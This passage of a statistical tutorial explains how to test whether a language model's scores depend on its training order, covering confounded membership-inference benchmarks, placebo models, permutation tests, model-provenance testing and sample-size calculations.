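| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

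Checking only the dates mentioned in the Wikipedia texts found 52.3 per cent of the members, more than the best attack did. With preprints, a gap of one month gave a slight advantage. Papers from March 2023, the month the model GPT-4 was released, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template.

Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own classifier, which had AUCs from 0.60 to 0.997 on datasets of this kind. The AUC was 0.997 for the Gutenberg books, even though their collectors had tried to prevent the problem by choosing members and non-members with similar publication years. This was mainly because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to the beginning and end of each book. Removing the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.89.

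By contrast, when Meeus and colleagues applied the classifier to the Pile's own random split into training and test text, the AUCs for seven sources were between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The older attacks and five newer ones, tested against a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, also did no better than guessing on nearly all the randomly split text. This suggests that much of the attacks' earlier success came from differences between the groups. The later OLMo-Detect benchmark uses matched groups to address this problem.

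The same mistake can occur in a timing analysis that compares trained text with a validation set from another source, or text from an early training stage with text from a later one. If the model predicts one group better, researchers should first check whether a classifier could tell the groups apart without using the model.

A pass also calls for caution, because the test can miss small imbalances. Even if the random split gave Meeus and colleagues 1,000 texts on each side, each test used only about 200 from each. The AUC then has a standard error of about 0.03, equivalent to a correlation with position of 0.06. That is easily precise enough to detect the imbalance in WikiMIA, but far too imprecise to rule out an imbalance of 0.005. Meeus and colleagues also warn that an AUC near 0.5 does not prove that two groups have the same distribution.

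Groups that match on average can also differ in their rare texts. Das and colleagues give an example from a dataset of image captions whose makers had chosen members and non-members to be hard to tell apart. The non-members' captions came from a translation program that never produced certain characters, such as a non-breaking space. By searching for short strings of characters, they identified 8.9 per cent of the members with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best attack. A timing analysis can therefore benefit from searching for rare strings concentrated in one part of the run, as well as testing the average text.

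### Using a placebo model

A placebo model reduces each text to a single number, its loss, which measures how hard the text is to predict. This difficulty is the property most likely to distort a timing estimate. Because the test correlates only one number with position, it can detect smaller imbalances than a classifier that uses a thousand word counts.

The best placebo is a model trained on the same text as the target model but in an independent order, so the same texts are easy or hard for both. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that pythia-1.4b produced output more similar to that of pythia-1.4b-deduped, an independently trained model, than to that of one of pythia-1.4b's own fine-tuned versions (0.80 versus 0.77 on their similarity measure). They also tested a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia trained with a different seed against the standard and deduplicated orders, and found no sign of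 a correlation with either (p = 0.59 and 0.54, respectively).

They also tested many models against training orders that those models had not followed, which gives a broader check. Excluding the mislabelled 2.8-billion-parameter model, the tables for Pythia, OLMo and their fine-tuned versions contain nearly 100 p-values from these tests. Two are below 0.02, about as many as chance would produce. The p-values are not independent, because many of the models share a base model, but they give no reason to doubt the shuffles.

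Whether the placebo tests are precise enough depends on the size of the claimed effect. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the standard order, the p-value of about $10^{-184}$ with 100,000 passages implies a correlation of roughly 0.09. An imbalance small enough for the placebo tests to miss could not explain an effect that large. The trace of the first epoch in OLMo-1.7 is harder to separate from an imbalance because its correlation was only about 0.002. Eight versions of OLMo and OLMo 2 were used as placebos for that order, with 5 million passages each, and none gave a p-value below 0.1. The margin of error on these correlations is about 0.0009, so an imbalance could explain part of the trace but probably not all of it.

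These p-values use scores adjusted by subtracting a reference model's score. If late text were easier for every model, the subtraction would remove most of the difference. The tests therefore support the paper's adjusted analysis better than they support a comparison of raw losses. Kuditipudi and colleagues do plot raw scores for one placebo, pythia-6.9b, against the training order of its counterpart trained on deduplicated data, and they describe the correlation as near zero.

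Raw scores also need far more text. With 20 million tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues could not detect the order effect in the raw scores of pythia-6.9b-deduped (p = 0.21), although that model had trained on the data in that order. A raw placebo test of the same size would miss an imbalance as large as the real effect. The analyst should test the placebo with the same texts and adjustment as the target model, and use more text if the interval is too wide.

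Researchers need the record of exposures to find problems in the target model's own training history, such as the repeats in a pooled shuffle of several epochs, because a placebo cannot reveal them.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed check can come from the loader, from the way the analyst sampled texts, or from the way the analyst dated them. To tell these apart, the analyst should repeat the check on the full order, with one row for each packed sequence and its assignment step:

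| Full order, by assignment step | Analyst's sample, by assignment step | Sample, by first or last exposure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | Imbalanced | Imbalanced | Loader or stages |
| Balanced | Imbalanced | Imbalanced | Sampling |
| Balanced | Balanced | Imbalanced | Dating |

Dating errors also have a recognisable pattern, in which the correlation between training position and copy count or document length changes sign when documents are dated by their first exposure instead of their last.

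Sampling errors often come from filters that treat the groups differently. Meeus and colleagues examined MIMIR, a dataset built by taking the Pile's random split and removing non-members that overlapped with the training data. For code from GitHub, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.51 on the random split to 0.68 after moderate filtering and 0.86 after aggressive filtering. So much code overlaps that mainly unusual files remained among the non-members. An analyst who removes late texts because they resemble early ones would create the same kind of difference between the groups.

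Simulation gives a more general test. The analyst reshuffles the packed sequences, applies the same sampling and dating rules, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the simulated orders are usually as imbalanced as the real one, the analyst's rules are producing the imbalance. If the real order is more imbalanced than most of the simulated ones, the loader or the order file is the more likely cause. The test uses only texts and positions, so no model has to score anything.

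When the loader is at fault, plotting batch composition at each step helps locate the problem. A sudden jump suggests a stage boundary, a new file or a restart, while a gradual drift suggests sorted data or an adaptive mix. After correcting for stages, the analyst should repeat the check within each stage.

If only the placebo test fails, the problem may be the placebo. For example, the mislabelled Pythia model would have failed as a placebo for the standard order. A second, unrelated placebo can settle this, because its scores should also be better on the late texts if those texts really are easier.

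### Repeating the analysis with other orders

Training the same model on the same texts in several orders gives stronger evidence, because a poem's position then changes from run to run while its content stays the same. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe models trained this way in *PolyPythias*, with ten runs on the standard Pile at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They released about 7,000 new checkpoints and suggest using the different orders to study memorisation, though their own analyses are about training stability.

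In most of these runs, the seed changes both the data order and the initial weights, but six additional runs at 160 million parameters change only one of them. According to the model notes in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection, three of the six differ from the original model only in data order and three only in initial weights.

The three runs with new data orders are good placebos for the original order because they started from the same weights and trained on the same texts. The three runs with new weights followed the original order, so they cannot be placebos, but they can be compared with the new-order runs. If the estimated timing effect varies much more among the runs with different orders than among those with different weights, it depends heavily on which texts happened to come before and after one another.

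With several runs, the analyst can compare each text with itself. Let $u_s(x)$ be the position of text $x$ in run $s$, scaled from 0 to 1, and fit

$$Y_s(x) = a_x + b_s + \beta\,u_s(x) + \text{noise}.$$

The term $a_x$ absorbs everything about the text that stays the same across runs, including its difficulty and copy count, and $b_s$ accounts for some runs being better than others. The timing effect $\beta$ is estimated only from changes in the text's position between runs. This extends the earlier comparison of two OLMo 2 runs. If the scores are equally similar between all pairs of runs, ten runs give a standard error a third as large as two runs do.

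This analysis has to use short passages rather than whole packed sequences because, as van der Wal and colleagues point out, each seed packs the documents differently. The analyst has to find the same passage in every training order and score it with the same preceding text in every model. Passages that appear only once in the training data are best, because a repeated passage has several positions in each run.

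At 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes and unusually poor test results, so the analyst should report the estimate with and without them. At the two smallest sizes, EleutherAI's collection lists both seeds 1 to 9 and models trained on the deduplicated Pile. The analyst should exclude the latter when comparing training orders on the standard Pile.

The main limitation is the size of the models. Lesci and colleagues found no lasting memorisation in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, so the smallest models may have little effect of timing to replicate. The 160- and 410-million-parameter runs are more promising, but they cannot show how large the effect is in a 12-billion-parameter model.

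The original Pythia models cannot replace these runs. The eight sizes trained on each version of the Pile share one training order, so the 16 models provide only two draws of the shuffle. If one stretch of an order happens to contain easy texts, all eight models trained in that order will score well on it.

Suppose an analyst scores the same 100,000 texts with all eight Pythia sizes and averages the eight correlations between score and training position. If the models' scores correlate at 0.95 with each other, chance imbalance gives the average a standard error of 0.0031, barely below the 0.0032 for a single model. With ten independent training orders, the standard error would fall to 0.0010, even if all ten models gave every text the same score. Agreement between Pythia sizes shows that a pattern holds across model capacities, but ruling out that it comes from one particular shuffle requires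 new orders.

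## Computing p-values and standard errors from the shuffle

Most analysts have only one run, and so one shuffle, so they need to know how easily chance could have produced their result. They can calculate this without assuming anything about the texts, because they know which other orders the loader could have drawn and how likely each one was. In this method, called randomisation inference, the analyst keeps the texts and their scores fixed, shuffles the positions again the same way the loader does, and counts how often a new shuffle gives a result at least as strong as the real one.

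### A test with five texts

Suppose a training run uses five texts in the order below, and the finished model gives them the scores shown. The scores are invented for this example, and rank 1 is the worst.

| Position | Text | Score | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court ruling | −2.6 | 2 |
| 2 | Poem | −2.8 | 1 |
| 3 | Essay | −2.4 | 3 |
| 4 | Recipe | −1.7 | 4 |
| 5 | Software licence | −0.5 | 5 |

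The null hypothesis is that each text would have had the same score in any other position. As a statistic we can use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranks of the scores with the positions:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{120} = 0.9,$$

where $d$ is the difference between a text's rank and its position. Five texts have 120 possible orders. One of them gives a correlation of 1, and four others, which each swap two neighbours, give 0.9. The p-value is therefore $5/120 = 0.042$.

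The licence is easy to predict and happened to come last, which helped produce the high correlation. The p-value already accounts for this, since a fifth of the 120 orders put the licence last.

With five units, the p-value cannot be below $1/120 \approx 0.008$. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) plots a model's average loss on five groups of texts that it trained on around steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. By step 140,000, the groups are ordered perfectly by recency, with the lowest loss on the most recent. A model trained in a different order shows no separation between the groups. If we treat each group as one unit, the perfect order has a p-value of 0.008, however many texts each group contains. Testing the texts individually uses much more of the information.

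### Testing whether one model derives from another

Kuditipudi and colleagues make the fullest use of this idea in their test of where a model came from. Suppose Alice trains a model and publishes its weights. Bob then offers his own model, and Alice suspects he made it by training her weights a little further. If he did, his model's scores should still depend partly on her training order, but they cannot if he trained his model independently, because her shuffle could not have influenced it.

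The null hypothesis is that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. The test also requires what Kuditipudi and colleagues call a shuffled transcript, meaning a list of texts and their training steps in which the steps are exchangeable. Alice then does three things:

1. She computes a statistic $\phi$ from Bob's model and her real order.
2. She redraws the order $m$ times and computes the statistic $\phi_j$ for each redraw.
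3. She calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \phi_j \ge \phi\}}{m+1}.$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real order as one of the draws. The algorithm printed in the paper effectively leaves out the real order, so it can return a p-value of exactly zero, although the accompanying theorem gives $1/(m+1)$ as the smallest possible value. The formula above agrees with the theorem.

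Under the null hypothesis, the real order and the $m$ redraws are $m+1$ draws from the same lottery, and Bob's model had no influence on which of them Alice used. The real order is therefore equally likely to rank first, last or anywhere in between. This argument doesn't depend on the content of the texts, so the p-value is valid for any mixture of licences, poems and court rulings. It is also valid for a random sample of the transcript.

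The correlation that Kuditipudi and colleagues compute is a rank correlation, like the one for the five texts. Reaching a p-value of $10^{-8}$ by redrawing would take about 100 million redraws, so they use a formula instead. They convert the correlation to

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and look it up in a t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. This is an approximation. For the five texts it gives 0.019 instead of 0.042, but with 100,000 texts the error is unimportant, unless someone wants to take an exponent like −184 literally.

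### Subtracting a second model's scores

Kuditipudi and colleagues correct for the difficulty of each text by subtracting an independent reference model's score on it. The p-value remains valid because the reference score does not depend on the shuffled order.

If the two models' scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their difference has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Using the difference therefore multiplies the number of texts needed by $2(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.95$, a tenth as many texts are needed, which is about the reported reduction.

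The choice of reference matters a great deal. They tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia trained on deduplicated data with several references and 20 million tokens of text:

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| pythia-6.9b | $8 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| pythia-1.4b | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| pythia-160m | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |

The best reference model is similar to the tested model in size and training data. A model of similar size from another family helps less than a small Pythia. These p-values can be compared only with one another, because the same model had a p-value of $10^{-135}$ in the main tests, which used a third as much text.

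An experiment with known assignments supports this ranking. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with AI2's run, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data. For documents inserted once, they estimate that 13 pairs are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the insertion at the 5 per cent level. The estimate rises to 14 pairs when the reference is another AI2 run trained on the same data in a different order, and to 87 when it is the checkpoint from the start of the stage.

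Subtracting the reference score gives it a weight of exactly one, which is not always best. In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2021) study programmes that reach different people at randomly chosen times. They show that subtracting any fixed multiple of an earlier outcome causes no bias, because random timing makes the groups equal beforehand on average. Difference-in-differences always uses a multiple of one. In a study of police training in Chicago, choosing the multiple that minimises the variance gave standard errors 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller.

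The same reasoning applies to reference models, but the gain is small when the reference is good. At $\rho = 0.95$, subtracting the best multiple leaves 9.75 per cent of the original variance, compared with 10 per cent for plain subtraction. At $\rho = 0.5$, plain subtraction leaves the variance unchanged, while the best multiple removes a quarter of it. Using the best multiple should therefore help most with a reference from another family, or with the "before" scores of texts used at the very start of a run.

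### Results for 41 Pythia and OLMo models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from the OLMo family. Nearly all had been trained further, for example to follow instructions. The abstract reports p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, though the tables contain seven exceptions, four from Pythia and three from OLMo.

All four Pythia exceptions have 1.4 billion parameters. Three of them predict ordinary pretraining text badly, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original model. Bob can thus hide his model's origin through further training, but in these cases the training also ruined much of the model's value. Small models are also harder to test. The original pythia-1.4b has a correlation of only about 0.03, so testing it would take about eight times as much text as testing the 12-billion-parameter version to reach the same p-value.

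The OLMo exceptions are milder, with p-values from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$. Two of them derive from OLMo-1.7, for which only the first epoch's order was available.

A Pythia model trained on deduplicated data has three p-values, one for the full order and one for each epoch. Anyone who reports the smallest should multiply it by three, as Kuditipudi and colleagues advise.

### What a small p-value shows

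A small p-value is evidence that the model's scores depend on the training order. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, because with enough text even a slight real correlation produces a tiny p-value.

An estimate with a confidence interval measures the size of the effect. If the effect is linear, a correlation $r$ means that moving a text from the start of the run to the end changes its score by $\sqrt{12}\,r\sigma$. With $r = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.017 per token. A sample of 315,000 texts would give a 95 per cent interval from 0.011 to 0.023 and a p-value of $10^{-8}$. This would be very strong evidence for an effect too small to notice in any one text.

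The analyst can also get such an interval from the redraws. To test whether the effect is 0.02 over the whole run, the analyst subtracts 0.02 times each text's position (on a scale from 0 to 1) from its score and repeats the permutation test. The interval contains every value that the test does not reject.

The p-value also does not identify the cause. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues, which repeated a stage of training in which the learning rate fell steadily to zero, shows that the final checkpoint can be misleading. A document inserted before update 4,000 had gained 0.084 per token, relative to its partner, by the next checkpoint, but only 21 per cent of this gain survived to the end. A document inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.022 and kept 82 per cent. About 0.018 remained in both cases.

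Early documents had a larger immediate effect, but it had more time to fade. These two differences nearly cancelled, so at the end of training the effect was almost the same for early and late documents, with a slope of only 0.0004 per 1,000 updates. An analyst with only the final checkpoint might wrongly conclude that the model forgets nothing. Under another learning-rate schedule, the differences might not cancel, and the same amount of forgetting could give a steep slope and a tiny p-value.

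### Duplicates in a permutation test

Duplicates do not invalidate a test with one row per copy, but they weaken the estimated effect of timing. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of repetition on research papers grew in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.726 for 32. If this holds elsewhere, the position of any one of 32 copies accounts for only a small part of the text's total gain.

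By contrast, *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that loss-based evidence of membership is flat from 1 to 1,000 copies. The two results are probably compatible. Comparing the losses of different sentences does not remove any of their differences in difficulty, whereas Banaei and colleagues removed most of those differences by using matched pairs and a nearly identical model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues date a repeated sequence by the last training step at which it appears, so a document with more copies tends to get a later date. Suppose a shuffle places two copies of a licence and one copy of an essay in three slots. The licence has the later date unless the essay gets the third slot, which means it has the later date in two shuffles out of three. Simply permuting the two dates would give this order a probability of one half instead of two thirds.

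The resulting error could matter in a large sample. Suppose that 2 per cent of the sequences have two copies, and that their adjusted scores are half a standard deviation better than the rest. On average their last copy comes two thirds of the way through the run instead of halfway, which creates a false correlation of about

$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times \sqrt{12} = 0.006.$$

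With a million sequences, this bias is nearly six standard errors from zero, even for a model that never trained on the data. Unrelated models showed no such bias in the Pythia tests, so repeats were probably rarer than assumed here or the reference model removed most of the difference. Analysts who want to use last exposure can avoid relying on this by redrawing the positions of all the copies, working out each text's new last exposure, and then computing the statistic. The redraws have the same tendency towards late dates as the real order, so the p-value is valid.

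### Matching the redraws to the loader

Each redraw should be an order the loader could have produced. Suppose the five texts above came from two stages, with the ruling, the poem and the essay in the first and the recipe and the licence in the second. The loader could then have produced only $3! \times 2! = 12$ orders. Four of them have a correlation of at least 0.9, so the p-value rises from 0.042 to 0.33. Most of the apparent evidence came from the developers' decision to put the easy texts in the second stage.

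Other loaders require other restrictions:

| How the run used the text | What to redraw | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Stages with different mixes | Positions within each stage | The texts in each stage |
| Short documents sharing a sequence | Positions of whole sequences | The documents in each sequence |
| Blocks of neighbouring sequences | Positions of whole blocks | The sequences in each block |
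| Separately shuffled epochs | The full order of each epoch | The texts in the dataset |
| Texts dated by first or last exposure | Positions of all copies, before dating the texts again | The number of copies |

Pythia's loader shuffled the documents, cut them into sequences, and then shuffled the sequences. The analyst needs to redraw only the second shuffle. It gave each sequence a random position regardless of the first shuffle's outcome, so the test can treat the contents of the sequences as fixed.

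Restrictions on the shuffle reduce the number of possible orders. Five blocks moved as whole units have only 120 possible orders, even if each block holds a million sequences. The number of units the loader moved separately therefore limits how strong the evidence can be.

### How many sequences are enough

The correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a one-sided p-value of $10^{-8}$ corresponds to 5.61 standard errors. For a correlation of 0.01, the number of sequences is

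$$n = \left(\frac{5.61}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 315{,}000.$$

An analyst planning a study needs more than this. If the true correlation is 0.01, a sample of 315,000 will give a higher correlation half of the time and a lower one the other half, so the p-value has only an even chance of reaching $10^{-8}$. For an 80 per cent chance, replace 5.61 with $5.61 + 0.84 = 6.45$:

| True correlation | Even chance of $p \le 10^{-8}$ | 80 per cent chance |
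|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 4,100 |
| 0.01 | 315,000 | 417,000 |
| 0.001 | 31.5 million | 41.7 million |

At the speed quoted earlier for 64-token passages, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scores 315,000 passages in about 24 minutes, and a reference model of the same size takes about another 24 minutes. A p-value threshold of $10^{-8}$ is appropriate for an accusation of theft, but a study of timing can use a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which needs only about 62,000 sequences to detect a correlation of 0.01 with 80 per cent power.

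The test's power also depends on where in a training sequence the passages come from. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, Kuditipudi and colleagues found the strongest signal in the first tokens of each sequence. For a given number of tokens, passage length made little difference, which makes many short openings a good choice. Biderman and colleagues also used openings in their recitation test, so, as Potts points out, their choice of passage can't explain why they found no effect of order.

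Imprecise scores reduce the test's power but don't make it invalid. Kuditipudi and colleagues treated OLMo as if it returned only generated text, and estimated its probabilities by checking whether it produced the right next token. With a single attempt per passage and three million passages, the p-value was still $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$.

The calculation changes if the rows are short documents that share sequences. With $k$ documents in each sequence and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of documents in the same sequence, the variance of an average grows by the factor

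$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With four documents per sequence and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is multiplied by $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. The standard error is therefore 38 per cent larger than for independent documents, so a result that appears to be 3 standard errors from zero is actually 2.2 standard errors away. Matching the precision of 315,000 independent rows takes about 600,000 documents in 150,000 sequences.

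The correlation $\rho$ depends heavily on the loader. Pythia's documents have random neighbours, so $\rho$ should be close to zero and the correction small. In OLMo the neighbours may be pages from the same website, so a $\rho$ of 0.3 is plausible. Averaging the scores within each sequence and using one row per sequence avoids estimating $\rho$.

### Permutation and bootstrap

Lesci and colleagues used a bootstrap based on a method by the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna. It reweights the sampled texts but leaves each one with its actual step and scores. This measures how much the estimates would change if the analyst had drawn other texts from the same population. A permutation test instead shows how large an estimate could arise from the texts' positions alone if the null hypothesis were true.

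The bootstrap also corrects for the number of estimates. With 95 groups and a checkpoint after each, there are 4,560 pairs of a group and a later checkpoint. Separate tests at the 5 per cent level would flag about 228 by chance. The joint intervals that Lesci and colleagues report prevent this. A permutation test can do the same if the analyst records the largest statistic from each redraw and compares the real results with those maxima.

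For a simple comparison of two groups, random sampling and random assignment give the same standard error, $\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the scores and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. The two differ when the analyst scores every text in the run, because no sampling error remains but chance still decided which texts came late. Roth and Sant'Anna take the random-assignment view, treating the units and their potential outcomes as fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the timing.

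A permutation test can give wrong p-values when timing affects individual texts but has no effect on average. Suppose late training helps some texts and harms others, so that 1,000 late texts have a standard deviation of 1.0 and 10,000 early ones have 0.5. The difference in averages has a standard error of 0.032. The redraws mix the two groups, so the differences they produce have a standard deviation of only 0.019, and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level wrongly finds an average effect about 17 per cent of the time. Roth and Sant'Anna recommend dividing the difference by its standard error, in the real data and in every redraw. The test then remains exact if timing affects no text, and is approximately valid in large samples if the effects merely average to zero.

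For the same reason, the spread of the redraws should not serve as a standard error. Banaei and colleagues tested their average effect of 0.0221 by randomly swapping which document in each pair counted as the inserted one. The real average was 40 standard deviations from the centre of the redraws, which implies a spread of about 0.00055, while the standard error of the estimate is 0.00044. The redraws vary more because each swap reverses the sign of a pair's difference, so the real effect adds to their spread.

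Both methods use the scores of a single finished model, so neither shows what would happen if the developers trained the model again in a new order. Finding out requires new training runs, and the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether an OLMo 2 model had produced a given text, they had only two copies of the model with reshuffled training orders for comparison, so a rank-based p-value could not have been lower than one third.

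Instead, they measured how many standard deviations separated the text's likelihood under the original model from its average likelihood under the copies, and converted this distance to a p-value using the normal distribution. With 640 tokens of text from the 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was 0.0014. Checks on small models suggested that the approximation was conservative, but two copies are too few for it to be reliable. A distance of three standard deviations gives a p-value of 0.001 under the normal distribution, but about 0.12 after allowing for a standard deviation estimated from only two values. An exact p-value of 0.05 from ranks alone would have required 19 copies.
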